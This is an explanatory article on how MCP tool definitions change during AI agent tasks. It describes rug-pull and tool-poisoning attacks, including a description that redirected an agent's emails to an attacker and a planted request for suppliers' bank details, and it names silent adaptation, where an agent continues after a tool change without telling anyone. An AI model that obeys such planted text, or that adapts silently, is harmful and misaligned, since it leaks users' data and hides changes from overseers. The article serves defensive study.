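# How AI agents should handle changes in a tool during a task

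## How an agent learns what its tools do

An AI agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task over many steps, such as reconciling accounts or fixing a software bug. The model produces only text, so it needs tools to look something up or change anything outside the conversation. Tools are functions that other software runs when the model requests them, such as a database query or a program that sends mail. Often someone other than the people running the agent publishes these tools, along with a short description of how to use them, and can change the tools and descriptions at any time, including during a task.

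A publisher may change a tool for good reasons. An attacker may also wait until the user has approved a harmless tool and then make it harmful, which security researchers call a rug pull. In either case, the model, the software around it or the user has to notice the change and decide whether the work may continue. Which of them should do this is not obvious, and depends largely on who learns of the change and when.

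### From definition to call

A tool call is structured output in which the model names a tool and gives values for its arguments. The model does not run the tool itself. The software around it, called the client, reads the call, passes it to the server and puts the result back into the conversation. The server is the program that offers the tools and publishes their definitions. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard for communication between client and server. According to *MCP 2026 changes the rules* (Granados, 2026), Anthropic introduced it in 2024 to connect AI applications with external systems. The current revision is dated 28 July 2026.

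Take an agent that must notify 40 suppliers of the balance on their accounts. It has two tools, `get_balance(supplier)` and `send_notice(recipient, text)`. Before the model can use either, the client sends the server a request named `tools/list`, and the server replies with its tool definitions. The one for `send_notice` might look like this:

```json
{
  "name": "send_notice",
  "description": "Send a written notice to one supplier.",
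  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "recipient": { "type": "string", "description": "Email address" },
      "text": { "type": "string" }
    },
    "required": ["recipient", "text"]
  }
}
```

The description is ordinary prose for the model to read. The input schema is machine-readable and lists the arguments, the kind of value each may take, and which ones a call must include. Model Context Protocol's specification page *Tools* (2026) also allows a definition to contain a display title, icons, an output schema that describes the structure of the results, and annotations, which are hints about how the tool behaves. The definition has no field for a version number.

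The client copies these definitions into the model's prompt. The model reads them with the user's instruction and writes a call to `get_balance` for the first supplier. The client sends the call to the server as a `tools/call` request, and the server returns a result, perhaps a line of text giving the amount. The model then writes the notice and calls `send_notice`. Each request contains the tool's name and arguments, along with some details about the client and the protocol version. Neither request identifies the definition the model read, so a server that has since changed the tool cannot detect that the model wrote the call using the old definition.

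The user can step in after the model makes a call and before the client sends the request. Model Context Protocol recommends that a human should always be able to deny a call, that the application should make clear which tools the model has, and that it should show the user the inputs before sending them to the server. In a specification, "should" is weaker than "must". Because these recommendations concern calls, a strict client would show the user of the supplier agent 80 prompts, one for each balance and one for each notice, and few people will read 80 prompts with care. The protocol's maintainers acknowledge in a Model Context Protocol (2026) blog post on annotations that developers of autonomous agents treat confirmations as friction, and that most clients treat the installation of a server as a sign that the user trusts it. So the user's effective approval usually comes early, is based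 on the tool definitions at that time, and covers every later call.

### A change after the 17th notice

Suppose the agent has sent 17 notices when the server's operator publishes a new definition of `send_notice`, adding a third, optional argument, `copy_to`, for an address that will receive a copy of each notice. The protocol allows this. A server's set of tools may change over time and may differ with the client's credentials, but it must not vary between connections or as a side effect of other requests. A server that follows the protocol therefore doesn't change its tools because the agent has sent 17 notices. The change comes from outside the task, so the agent's own work gives it no warning.

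A client can learn of the change by notification. A server that declares that it announces changes should send a `list_changed` message. Since the July 2026 revision of Model Context Protocol, the client has to open a long-lived stream with a `subscriptions/listen` request that asks for notifications about tools, and the server must not send any type of notification that the client did not request. The message reports that the list has changed and carries a tag for the subscription, but it does not name the tool or describe the difference. The client must send `tools/list` again, and it can tell that `copy_to` is new only if it kept the old list and compares the two.

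It is also somewhat unclear when a server should send the message. The page on tools mentions a change in the list of available tools, while the page on subscriptions mentions tools changing, which is broader. A server developer could read the narrower wording as covering only tools that are added or removed, and send nothing when a description is reworded.

The other mechanism is a time limit. Every reply to `tools/list` must now include a field called `ttlMs`, a time-to-live in milliseconds, during which the client may go on using its copy. McCaffrey (2026), in *TTL for List Results*, the proposal behind the field, gives the reasons. Many clients and servers have trouble keeping long-lived streams open, and a client that relies on notifications cannot tell a list that changes daily from one that changes every second. The web and the internet's naming system had long used expiry times for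 the same purpose. A copy is fresh as long as

now < time of receipt + `ttlMs`

and once it is stale the client should fetch the list again the next time it needs it. A notification makes the copy stale at once, whatever time remains.

In the supplier example, suppose the client fetched the list at 9:00:00 with a time-to-live of five minutes (300,000 milliseconds), and the agent sends a notice every ten seconds. The 17th notice goes out at 9:02:50, and the operator publishes the new definition a moment later. A client that relies on the time limit alone treats its copy as fresh until 9:05:00, so the model writes twelve more notices, the 18th to the 29th, from the old definition and gets the new one only for the 30th. McCaffrey calls the time-to-live a "freshness estimate, not a guarantee", and the server may change the list before the time-to-live expires.

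If the operator had made `copy_to` compulsory, the 18th call would have failed, and the failure would have signalled that something had changed. Model Context Protocol's *Caching* allows a client to fetch the tool list early when an unexpected error suggests that its copy is out of date. The specification also classes a rejected argument as a tool execution error, which clients should pass to the model so that it can correct itself and try again. If the error showed that `copy_to` was missing, the model could supply an address and carry on. Adjusting to a changed tool in this way and continuing without telling anyone is called silent adaptation.

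None of this requires the user's consent. The update sequence in Model Context Protocol involves only the model, the client and the server. After a notification arrives, the client requests the tool list and the server returns the updated tools. In Model Context Protocol's *Subscribe to changes*, a guide to the official TypeScript library, the sample code responds to a notification by fetching the new list and printing the number of tools in it. A client's developer can also compare the new list with the old one and prompt the user again, but the specification requires neither. That leaves the recommended check on individual calls. A user who still read every notice might spot an unfamiliar address in the 30th, but a user who had approved the tool for the whole task would not see the notices.

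Some clients have also been slow to act on notifications. A user's report on the forum of the code editor Cursor, *MCP: notifications/tools/list_changed not acted on mid-session*, describes a server that starts with one tool, adds a second and announces it. The second tool stayed unavailable until the session restarted, and the user reports the same behaviour in Anthropic's Claude Code. This spares an agent a change of definitions in the middle of a task, but the agent goes on calling a tool that may no longer match the definition it has.

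### What the model sees

A language model keeps nothing between requests. Anthropic explains in its account of caching in Claude Code that the client resends the full context with every request, including all earlier messages and tool results. This context also includes the tool definitions. Anthropic's interface builds them into a system prompt, where they come before the developer's own instructions, according to the company's *Define tools*. Anthropic's *Tool use with prompt caching* gives the overall order as tools, then system prompt, then messages.

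If the client replaces the old `send_notice` definition with the new one in its next request, the old text is gone. The prompt now opens with a `send_notice` that takes three arguments, 17 calls with two arguments each appear further down, and nothing marks the point at which the definition changed. The model can compare the new definition only with those calls and their results, which are poor evidence of a change. Because `copy_to` is optional, one would expect to find 17 calls without it even if the argument had been there from the start. A new required argument would create a visible mismatch with the earlier calls, but a reworded description would leave no trace unless the model had quoted or paraphrased the old wording earlier in the conversation.

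When a tool's definition changes, an agent may lose even the paraphrase in its earlier reasoning. Recent Claude models return their reasoning in "thinking blocks", which the client sends back on later turns so that the model can build on them. According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, each block on these models is tied to everything that came before it, including tool definitions. If a definition has changed, the request can fail with an error, or the interface drops the affected blocks and the model continues without that reasoning. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes*, this check began on 1 September 2026 with the release of Claude Fable 5.1, and the error is the default for accounts created on or after 31 August.

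Changing a tool definition in place also requires extra processing. When the start of a prompt matches an earlier request, the interface reuses its processing of that part. The definitions come first, so editing one forces the interface to process the entire conversation again. Anthropic therefore advises adding to a conversation without changing what is already there. When an agent has a long history, the extra processing gives the client's author a reason to choose one of two other arrangements.

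One approach is to keep the tool list from the first request for the whole conversation, as Claude Code does when it defers loading tools, its default on supported models. The other is to add definitions to the conversation history. The model finds a deferred tool through a search, and the interface inserts the tool's definition at that point, leaving the start of the prompt unchanged. If a client loaded a revised `send_notice` this way, the old definition would stay in the history above the new one, and the model could compare them. However, Anthropic describes this mechanism for tools that the model discovers as it works. A client would need its own rule for a tool whose text had changed since the model first loaded it.

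A related feature, in beta since 24 July 2026, lets a developer make a tool available to the model or withdraw it partway through a conversation. Anthropic tells developers to declare all the tools at the start, and that list stays fixed. The feature is useful for switching known tools on and off, but less so when a supplier has just rewritten a tool's definition, because the developer could not have declared the new text in advance.

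The client can also tell the model that a tool has changed. Anthropic's *Mid-conversation system messages* gives a change in the available tools as an example of a fact that an application may report partway through a conversation, with the developer's authority. The same page warns against putting outside text into such a message, because the model would treat it as the developer's instructions. A prudent client would therefore report that `send_notice` has changed but leave out the server's new description. This protection is only partial, because the description still has to reach the model as part of the tool's definition, and Anthropic's template puts that third-party text inside the system prompt.

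These details hold for Claude, and another vendor may arrange the prompt differently. However the prompt is arranged, a model can compare two versions of a tool definition only if both are in its context, and the client decides whether they are.

### Why a server's own hints carry little weight

One might hope to settle the matter by having each tool declare how dangerous it is, so that the client could let harmless changes through and stop at the rest. MCP has had a vocabulary for this since March 2025, in the form of four yes-or-no annotations. Model Context Protocol gives the value that a client should assume for each when the server is silent, and an example of what the client might do with it:

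| Hint | What it states | Assumed if absent | Possible use by a client |
|---|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool modifies nothing | No | Skip the confirmation prompt |
| `destructiveHint` | Its changes may destroy something | Yes | Warn before the call |
| `idempotentHint` | Repeating a call is safe | No | Retry after a failure |
| `openWorldHint` | It reaches outside parties | Yes | Examine the output for untrusted content |

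The default values are deliberately pessimistic. Clients assume that a tool without annotations might destroy data and interact with external systems. They must treat any annotations a server supplies as "untrusted unless they come from trusted servers".

A tool's annotations are written by the server's author, and nothing in the protocol checks them against the code. A server can mark a tool as read-only even if the tool deletes files. When the annotations were first under discussion, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, asked what use a flag would be to a client that knew it could not trust it. Basil Hosmer argued that clients should ignore all annotations from untrusted servers, even the title. As a compromise, every annotation is treated as a hint, and each client decides how far to trust it. A false title does little harm, but a false `readOnlyHint` is more serious because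 the hint is mainly used to let calls through without asking the user. If `get_balance` has that hint, the client may approve calls to it automatically, and a later version that also changes the supplier's record can keep the same hint. The maintainers advise relying on network controls and sandboxes for firm guarantees, since these restrict a program regardless of its annotations.

Both ways of learning about a change rely on the server, which sends the `list_changed` message and chooses the time-to-live. McCaffrey considers the risk from a misleading time-to-live minimal, since it is only a hint and a client that doesn't rely on it can fetch the list at any time. That seems right for stale copies, but fetching the list again does not protect against a new definition that arrives promptly and that nobody has approved. A malicious server can also change a definition without announcing it.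 To catch such changes, the client has to keep its own record of what the user approved and compare the current definition with it.

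## What counts as a change, and how often tools change

A client can check whether a tool's definition has changed by comparing the current definition with the approved one. This comparison doesn't show whether the tool's behaviour has changed, meaning what its calls return and what effects they have, because either the definition or the behaviour can change without the other.

| | Behaviour the same | Behaviour different |
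|---|---|---|
| Definition the same | A weather tool reports a new temperature | A Git server starts refusing a dangerous argument |
| Definition different | A publisher rewords a description and leaves the code alone | A GitHub tool starts creating private repositories by default, and its definition declares the new default |

Both cases in the right-hand column are real. Kim and Kang (2026), in *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning*, sent the same call to different releases of several MCP servers. In version 1.3 of GitHub's server, calling `create_repository` without the optional `private` argument requested a public repository. In version 1.4, which GitHub (2026) published on 17 June, the same call requests a private one. An agent that omitted the argument while creating ten repositories during the update could end up with some public and some private. The Git server, a reference implementation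 for the version-control program, kept the same definition for its tool between the releases of 25 November and 18 December 2025, but the tool's behavior changed. The older release wrongly treated an argument as a command-line option, which allowed a call to create a file it should not have been able to create. The newer release rejects that call.

### Five kinds of definition change

*MCPEvol-Bench* (Liu, Hu et al., 2026) lists 18 patterns of change found across 9,273 published versions of 515 MCP servers. Reworded descriptions, new tools, reworded arguments and new optional arguments were among the most common. Five broader categories are enough for deciding what an agent should do: rewording, narrowing, widening, a new or removed tool, and new instructions to the model.

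A rewording says the same thing differently. Narrowing and widening concern the input schema, and here an exact definition is available. Write [S] for the set of calls that a schema S accepts. Programmers usually ask whether a new schema S′ is backward compatible, that is, whether every old call still works:

[S] ⊆ [S′]

For an approval, the question runs the other way. The user agreed to what the old schema allowed, so what matters is whether the new one allows more. Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *SchemaCaps*, take the set K of arguments that matter and write π_K[S] for the combinations of values those arguments can have in accepted calls. A change gives the agent no new freedom over them if

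π_K[S′] ⊆ π_K[S]

A change that fails this test is a widening. One that passes it but rules out some calls that used to work is a narrowing. Whether a change fails the test is independent of whether it breaks old calls. A new compulsory argument does both, because it breaks every old call and lets the agent set something it could not set before. Omitting an argument also counts as giving it a value, which is the declared default if there is one and "server decides" otherwise. A schema can therefore widen without gaining an argument. For instance, if a compulsory argument becomes optional with no declared default, the agent can now leave the choice to the server.

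Widening is common (412 of the 580 backward-compatible schema changes in Ameur and colleagues' sample widened something) and often harmless. In January 2026, GitHub (2026) added a `base_ref` argument to two tools that hand work to its coding agent, so that the work could start from any branch of a project. But Desktop Commander, a server that runs commands on the user's computer, added a `shell` argument to its `execute_command` tool, which lets the agent choose the program that interprets a command. A rule about which commands are safe may no longer hold once the agent has that choice.

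Publishers add and remove whole tools for equally mundane reasons. In October 2025 GitHub (2025) merged several tools for pull requests (proposed changes to code) and shortened its default list to reduce the server's footprint. It told users that a missing tool had probably been merged into a new one with several functions. Later that month GitHub (2025) combined its tools for reviewing pull requests into a single tool, with an argument that selects the operation. This simplifies the server but complicates approvals, because a user who had approved only one of the old tools now faces one that can do everything the old tools did. In the histories that Liu and colleagues examined, publishers had modified 32.5% of the original tools and dropped another 22.1% by the latest version.

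New instructions to the model are harder to separate from rewording, because every description is meant to guide the model. A workable test is whether the new text includes a request for an action or information that the old text did not. Such a request can do damage even when no one intends harm. Liu and colleagues had a language model act as a developer and edit a tool for finding train tickets. Among other changes, the revised definition included a note that the agent could look up station codes with another tool. The agent did so, then searched only between two particular stations, whereas it had previously searched all trains between the two cities. Its score for the task fell from perfect to 5 out of 10.

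### The supplier example in five versions

Return to the agent that has sent 17 of its 40 notices. Suppose that the schema of `send_notice` also contains the line `"additionalProperties": false`, which rejects any argument the schema does not list. Without that line, JSON Schema, the format in which MCP servers write their schemas, accepts unlisted arguments. Five different things might now happen:

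| Change after the 17th notice | Definition changed | Tool's behaviour changed | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| The description becomes "Send a notice in writing to a single supplier" | Yes | No | Rewording |
| `text` may contain at most 500 characters | Yes | Probably | Narrowing |
| An optional argument, `copy_to`, appears | Yes | Yes | Widening |
| The description adds "Include the supplier's bank details" | Yes | No | New instruction |
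| `get_balance` returns cents instead of euros | No | Yes | No change to the definition |

The rewording should make no difference to the remaining 23 notices. The 500-character limit doesn't let the agent do anything new, but it can still cause harm. A notice over the limit will fail, and if the model shortens it and tries again, 23 suppliers may receive a notice without the paragraph on how to dispute the balance. The table has "probably" because the server may have already enforced the limit before declaring it.

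After `copy_to` is added, every old call is still valid and does what it did before. The risk begins when something, such as a line in the description, supplies an address for it. A formal comparison of schemas can miss a widening if the old schema was too loose. Without the `additionalProperties` line, the old schema would already have accepted a call with an unlisted `copy_to`, so the test would have found no widening. But the server presumably ignored the argument then and acts on it now, so for the user the change is a widening either way.

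The request for bank details changes what the agent does but not the tool's schema. `text` could always hold any string, including an account number, and the tool still sends whatever it receives. The request could conceivably be innocent, since an operator might want suppliers to confirm their account numbers before a payment run, but an attacker would use much the same words.

The switch to cents may well do the most damage, and it can't be detected by comparing definitions. For a supplier with a balance of €1,250, the tool now returns 125000, and the 18th notice gives the balance as €125,000. An output schema that required a number would accept both values. If the definition never mentioned a unit, the new result does not contradict it.

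### Cases that resist sorting

A tool can return different answers to identical calls without having changed. `get_balance` ought to return a new figure after a supplier sends an invoice. *ProbeID* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) repeated identical calls to tools on real MCP servers three times. Even with timestamps and similar fields stripped out, answers varied on four of the 14 servers that gave usable ones. For example, air quality readings differed between calls, and a search of software documentation ranked its results differently.

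Chen and colleagues therefore count a variable tool as changed only if its answers later differ by more than they did across those first repetitions. This rule is sensible, but it will count a weather tool as changed whenever the weather changes enough. Over eleven weeks, seven of 59 tools changed their answers while their version numbers stayed fixed, and three of those seven gave weather readings. The aim is to find out whether the relation between a tool's inputs and outputs has changed, and a handful of outputs is indirect evidence of that.

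Bug fixes raise a different problem, because they bring a tool's behaviour closer to what its definition declares. Kim and Kang give the example of DBHub, a server for querying databases. In version 0.22.2, a call could alter a database even in read-only mode, and version 0.22.6 refuses the same call. Few users would object, but a fix like this may still matter to work in progress. Suppose the description of `get_balance` had always promised cents, but the tool returned euros by mistake. The model would have divided each figure by 100, so the first 17 suppliers would have received notices for amounts such as €12.50 instead of €1,250. After the fix, the remaining notices would be right, but somebody would need to correct the ones already sent.

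An update can also roll out gradually, so that a tool behaves in two ways at once. Kim and Kang ran old and new copies of GitHub's server side by side, as operators do during such a rollout, and the same call requested either a public or a private repository depending on which copy received it. An agent that checks the tool with one call may therefore see the behaviour of one copy, while its next call goes to the other.

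Some software reveals its capabilities in stages by design. *SoK* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists this "progressive disclosure" among the standard patterns for packaging agents' skills, which are reusable procedures that an agent can load. MCP has limited how servers can do this. According to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), the July 2026 revision removed sessions, and a server that must remember something between calls now issues a handle that the client passes back as an ordinary argument. But the tool list can still depend on credentials, so an agent that signs in with wider permissions halfway through a task may receive a longer list even though the publisher has changed nothing. For the user this amounts to a new tool, because the agent can now call something the user never approved. If a tool appears late only because the client held back its definition until the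 model needed it, that is not a change, provided the client has had the same definition since the approval.

Small changes can also add up to a large one. Ameur and colleagues describe how a server might introduce an argument in two releases. In the supplier example, the first release would drop `"additionalProperties": false`. A client that looks only for new named arguments would find none. The second release would declare `copy_to`, but this would allow nothing that the first release didn't, because the loosened schema already accepted any argument. Only a comparison with the approved definition shows the full change.

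For schemas, there is a reassuring result about long chains of changes. If no single step widens the schema, the last version allows nothing that the first did not:

π_K[Sₙ] ⊆ … ⊆ π_K[S₁] ⊆ π_K[S₀]

Ameur and colleagues verified the proof with Coq, a proof checker. The proof depends on being able to tell that one schema allows no more than another, and prose has no comparable test. A description could change from "Send a written notice" to a request for bank details through ten small rewordings, none of which looks alarming. Each new description therefore also has to be compared with the approved text, rather than with the previous version.

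### How often the official registry changes

Publishers list their servers in an official MCP registry. In *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, Bharti (2026) reconstructed 120 observations of the registry over the 89 days from 30 April to 28 July 2026, covering 19,099 servers. For each server at each observation, Bharti computed one hash (a short fingerprint of a text) of the whole entry and another of its description, so any edit would produce a different hash.

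On a median day, 1.465% of entries changed. It is tempting to turn this into a forecast by compounding. If 98.535% of entries survive each day unchanged, the share that has changed after *n* days should be

1 − (1 − 0.01465)ⁿ

which gives 73.1% for 89 days. Bharti also followed groups of servers directly and counted those that had changed at least once:

| Period | Entries changed, by compounding | Entries changed, measured | Description texts changed, measured |
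|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 35.8% | 11.9% | 3.3% |
| 60 days | 58.7% | 16.3% | 5.5% |
| 89 days | 73.1% | 19.1% | 6.9% |

The 30-day figure for entries is the most reliable, because three groups followed over separate months gave results between 11.4% and 12.3%. Bharti treats the 89-day figure as a weak trend because the data cover only one full period of that length.

Compounding the daily rate overestimates how many servers change because it assumes that servers that have changed before are no more likely than others to change again. Suppose a registry has 100 servers, of which one changes every day and the other 99 never do. The daily rate is 1%, so compounding predicts that 26% will have changed after 30 days, when the true figure is 1%. Changes in the real registry are also concentrated in a minority of servers, though less extremely. Among the 18,748 servers that Bharti could follow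 for long enough, 4,652 accounted for all 15,805 changes, and three-quarters never changed. The 5% of servers that changed most often accounted for 61% of the changes. New entries also change more often than old ones.

For a task that lasts an hour, the daily rate is the better starting point: 1.465% a day is about one entry in 1,600 per hour. If live tools changed at that pace, an agent using ten servers would encounter a change in roughly one such task in 160, and far more often if it relied on one of the busy servers. But users often approve a server once and keep it for months, so tools probably change more often between the approval and the task than during the task.

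These figures describe the registry, not the tools. The "description" in Bharti's data is a blurb of at most 100 characters about the server as a whole, and a publisher can rewrite every tool definition without changing it. *Remote MCP Endpoints After the Stateless Revision* (2026) draws the same distinction between registry metadata and live behaviour, and points out that Bharti's observations end on the day of the July revision. Live definitions might change more or less often than registry entries, and the registry cannot show which. Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, checked all 72,606 version records in the registry in August 2026 and found no tool definitions.

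### What a change says about an attack

Kraishan's census also gives some idea of how common ordinary changes are compared with attacks. Of the 21,643 servers in the registry, 4,547, or about 21%, had changed their description, software packages or network address between published versions. Of these, 370 had moved to a different host under the same name, and a hijacked server would look the same from outside. Kraishan judges that "most are surely routine migrations". A scan of the source code of 14,353 servers for instructions hidden in tool descriptions, the best-known attack on MCP users, found none. The upper end of the confidence interval was 0.027%, or about four servers.

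The scan looked for known patterns in published code, so it would miss disguised instructions and any operator who runs something different from what the repository contains. The true number of attacks is therefore unknown. There is also some evidence that change goes with poor security, since servers that had altered a description or destination under an unchanged name had nearly three times the odds of a serious weakness, such as accepting connections without authentication. Kraishan favors the explanation that careless maintainers produce both the changes and the weaknesses, which is a reason to be wary of the server but not a sign that anyone is attacking its users.

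A change in a tool is weak evidence of an attack, even if we assume many attacks go undetected. Publishers fix bugs, merge tools and choose safer defaults all the time, so a client that treated every change as an attack would nearly always be wrong. The content of the change is better evidence. A new request for suppliers' bank details deserves more suspicion than a reworded sentence, whoever published it.

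## Changes made by an attacker after approval

Suppose the new version of `send_notice` asks for suppliers' bank details because an attacker wants them. The user approved an earlier version that never asked for them, and that approval now works in the attacker's favour, since the client already lets the agent call the tool. This is a rug pull. Three other attacks can do similar damage, but nothing in the approved tool has to change for them to work:

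| Attack | In the supplier example | Does comparing definitions reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| Rug pull | The approved `send_notice` later asks for bank details, or starts copying notices to a stranger | Only if the definition changed |
| Malicious from the start | `send_notice` already asked for bank details when the user approved it | No |
| Impostor | Another publisher offers a `send_notice` with the same name and description | No, the texts match |
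| Instructions in returned data | `get_balance` correctly returns a supplier's record, in which the supplier has written orders for the agent | No, the tool is the same |

The literature does not use these names consistently. Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (2025) uses "tool poisoning" for instructions to the model hidden in a tool's description, while *ETDI* (Bhatt, Narajala and Habler, 2025) uses it for a tool that impersonates another. "Rug pull" refers to when the harm arrives, so a rug pull is also tool poisoning in Invariant Labs' sense if the change adds hidden instructions to a clean description. *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (2026) notes that a server's text can reach the model through the tool's description and the notes on its arguments, which are part of the tool's definition, and through the results of calls, which are not.

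*MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) sorts attacks by the kind of remedy they need. It groups rug pulls with impostors under identity and supply chain, and gives poisoned descriptions and instructions in returned data a category each. This division is sensible, although a rug pull that rewrites a description needs the remedies for both supply-chain attacks and poisoned descriptions.

### From a warning to a definition

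On 1 April 2025, the security company Invariant Labs warned that a server can change a tool's description after the client has approved it. It compared this with attacks on PyPI, the main index of Python packages, in which a package becomes harmful after its first upload. Ten days later, *Introducing MCP-Scan* (Invariant Labs, 2025) announced a scanner for such changes. That same month, the software developer Willison (2025) repeated Elena Cross's example of a tool that looks safe on day one but is sending the user's keys to an attacker by day seven.

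In one experiment in the notice, the researchers connected the code editor Cursor to a trusted email server and to a malicious server whose only tool added numbers. Text in the adding tool's description made the agent send every email to the attacker, even when the user had named another recipient. The agent never needed to call the adding tool. Invariant Labs points out that if a rug pull introduced such text later, the user's log would show only trusted tools being used. A client therefore has to check the definitions of all tools on every connected server, including tools the agent never calls.

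In June 2025, the *ETDI* paper by Bhatt and colleagues defined a rug pull more broadly, as any malicious change to an approved tool's functionality, data access or required permissions that does not trigger a new request for consent. The paper traces the attack to four weaknesses: a server's code can change without the client's knowledge, clients don't recheck the full definition before each call, a change that keeps the old name or version number prompts no new approval, and people seldom look again at a tool they have already vetted. To prevent the attack, the paper proposes that publishers sign their tool definitions.

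Their example is a tool that downloads desktop wallpaper. The user lets it use the internet and change the desktop picture. Weeks later, its operator changes the server code so that the tool also searches the user's documents for financial files and uploads them. The tool's name and version number stay the same. This goes further than Invariant Labs' account, because the description may never change. The example is invented, and *Exposed by Design* (2026) notes that the formal work on rug pulls did not include any large-scale measurement. Three months later, however, a real package did something very similar.

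### An email tool that copied every message

Postmark is a service that sends email for companies. In September 2025, somebody published `postmark-mcp` on npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages. It was an MCP server that let agents send email through Postmark. According to the security company Koi, which discovered the attack, the first fifteen versions worked as promised. Version 1.0.16 added one line of code that sent a blind copy of every email to an address the publisher controlled. The copied emails could include password resets, invoices and internal memos.

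The attacker also passed the package off as Postmark's. Postmark stated that it had no connection to the package and had never published its own MCP server on npm. Koi found that the attacker had taken the code from Postmark's genuine repository. Users had therefore approved a tool from the wrong publisher before it became malicious, and checking the publisher's identity could have stopped the attack before the first email.

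Comparing tool definitions would not have revealed the attack. Snyk's *Malicious MCP Server on npm postmark-mcp Harvests Emails* reprints the code of version 1.0.18 and finds that the blind copy is the only notable difference from the last clean version. The tool's inputs stayed the same, and the server added the extra address after it received the call, so a user who read every call before approving it would have seen the right recipient, subject and text. The code also still reported the server's version to clients as 1.0.0, so checking that number would not have revealed the change either.

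Snyk's timeline dates version 1.0.0 to 15 September, and PolicyLayer, a security vendor, dates version 1.0.16 to 17 September. These dates suggest that the clean record lasted about two days, much less time than Koi implies when it describes the tool as having become part of developers' daily work. An attacker can publish many harmless versions with little effort, so a client should not treat a long list of them as a sign of a long history.

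The number of victims is uncertain. Koi guessed that 300 organisations were affected and that 3,000 to 15,000 emails were stolen each day. It assumed 1,500 downloads a week, a fifth of them in active use, each by an organisation that sent 10 to 50 emails a day. The Hacker News (2025) reports 1,643 downloads in total, some of which may have been of clean versions. This total is compatible with Koi's weekly figure because the package was available for only about ten days.

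PolicyLayer also explains that many clients start a server by fetching its latest release, so someone who installed a good version can get a bad one the next time they open the program, without a prompt. The publisher deleted `postmark-mcp` from npm after Koi asked for an explanation, and by 25 September Snyk could no longer find it there. Deletion stopped new installations but left existing copies running. Users had to remove the package themselves and replace any password or key that had passed through their email.

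### A code editor that checked only the name

The second case is a flaw in a client, Cursor, which *CVE-2025-54136* (Charikov, Zaikin and Vanunu, 2025) describes. A project can contain a configuration file that lists MCP servers. Each entry has a name, a command that starts the server on the user's computer, and the arguments for that command. Teams share this file along with their code. Cursor asked the user to approve each new entry but stored the approval under the entry's name alone. Anyone who could edit the file could later put a different command under the same name, and Cursor would run it without asking.

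The researchers, from the security company Check Point, named the flaw MCPoison and showed that it gave an attacker control of the victim's computer each time the victim opened the project. Developers' computers often hold source code and credentials for cloud services. However, according to MITRE's *Cursor's Modification of MCP Server Definitions Bypasses Manual Re-approvals* (2025), the attacker needed permission to change a shared repository that contained an already approved server, or some other way to write files on the victim's computer. The flaw affected Cursor versions up to 1.2.4 and has a severity score of 7.2 out of 10. An assessment added to the MITRE record on 4 August 2025 lists no exploitation, and Tenable, another security company, found that nobody had used the flaw before its disclosure.

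Check Point reported the problem on 16 July 2025, and Cursor released version 1.3 on 29 July. Since then, any edit to an entry, even an added space, triggers a new approval request. This rule treats harmless and harmful edits alike, but it fixes the problem. It was easy to apply because the approved text and the new text were both in a file on the user's computer.

### Takeovers of honest packages

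The attacker didn't have to break into a publisher's account in either case. Later attackers did break into accounts, or used one whose access nobody had withdrawn. In November 2025, a self-spreading program infected the MCP server of Postman, which makes software for testing web services (OSV, *MAL-2025-190909*, 2025). OSV is a public database of problems in open-source software. In May 2026, OSV's *MAL-2026-3448* (2026) reported malicious code in the package `@squawk/mcp` and advised treating any computer that had it as fully compromised. OSV lists only versions 0.9.1 to 0.9.5 as affected and links them to a wider attack on npm packages. This suggests that earlier versions were clean, though the record doesn't confirm this.

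SafeDep's *Mastra npm Scope Takeover* describes the largest of these cases. In June 2026, an attacker republished 143 packages of Mastra, a framework for building agents, through the account of a former contributor whose access nobody had revoked. The attacker didn't change Mastra's own code but added one dependency, another package that npm installs automatically. This dependency installed a program that steals cryptocurrency. It had appeared on npm a day earlier in a harmless version, so a reviewer who inspected it then would have found nothing wrong. The attacker replaced that version with the harmful one minutes before republishing the Mastra packages.

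Such a release is a rug pull only for users who already had the package and updated it, because the tool changed after they approved it. For anyone who first installed it that morning, the tool was malicious from the start. Other 2026 packages were malicious from the start for every user. For example, OSV's *MAL-2026-10481* describes `polymarket-mcp-v2` as stealing credentials as soon as it is installed.

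These attacks harm the user's computer directly and need no change to a tool's definition. Pinning the server to one version does not always prevent them. Zorz (2026), in *Your pinned MCP server may not be as pinned as you think*, reports tests by the security company Corelight in which pinned MCP servers still silently fetched new versions of their dependencies.

### Web pages whose tools come and go

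MCP discourages servers from changing their tools in response to what an agent does, but such changes are normal on the web. WebMCP is a browser interface that lets a page offer tools to an agent, so the agent doesn't have to find and operate the page's buttons. Microsoft's *Expose site actions to AI agents with WebMCP* (2026) gives the example of a booking site with a tool for searching flights. WebMCP is still a draft, but Nabors's *Google and OpenAI Want Your Site to Talk to Agents* (2026) reports that it already works in a trial in Chrome and in ChatGPT's built-in browser.

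Google's *Imperative API* describes how a page can register a tool with a few lines of JavaScript and later withdraw it. At a March 2026 meeting minuted by W3C (2026), the web's main standards body, one participant argued that when a component disappears from a page, its tools should go too. A shop might therefore offer a `checkout` tool only while the basket contains something. A browser that asked the user about every change would interrupt ordinary shopping.

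Pages also run advertising and analytics scripts from other companies, any of which could register a tool. *WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (Lee, Chang et al., 2026) tested what would happen if an attacker controlled one of these scripts. The researchers gave GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash four tasks: searching a knowledge base, emailing a sales report, paying for an order and updating a driver. An attack succeeded if the agent called the attacker's tool and task data reached the attacker.

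In some runs the script took over the name of a genuine tool. The attack succeeded in 94% of runs when the script replaced the tool after a trigger, and in all runs when it registered the name before the page did. But the agents then completed fewer than one task in five, so a user might have noticed. Lee and colleagues attribute the low completion rate to their crude replacement tools, and think a careful attacker could keep the task going.

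The effect of timing is harder to interpret. In a separate test, replacing the tool before the agent started always worked, while replacing it at three later points never did, even though two of those points came before the agent's first call. The paper concludes that the replacement must come before the first call, but this explains neither those two failures nor the 94% in the main experiment. The results are therefore firmest for tools that were already false when the agent first saw them, which are closer to impostors than to rug pulls.

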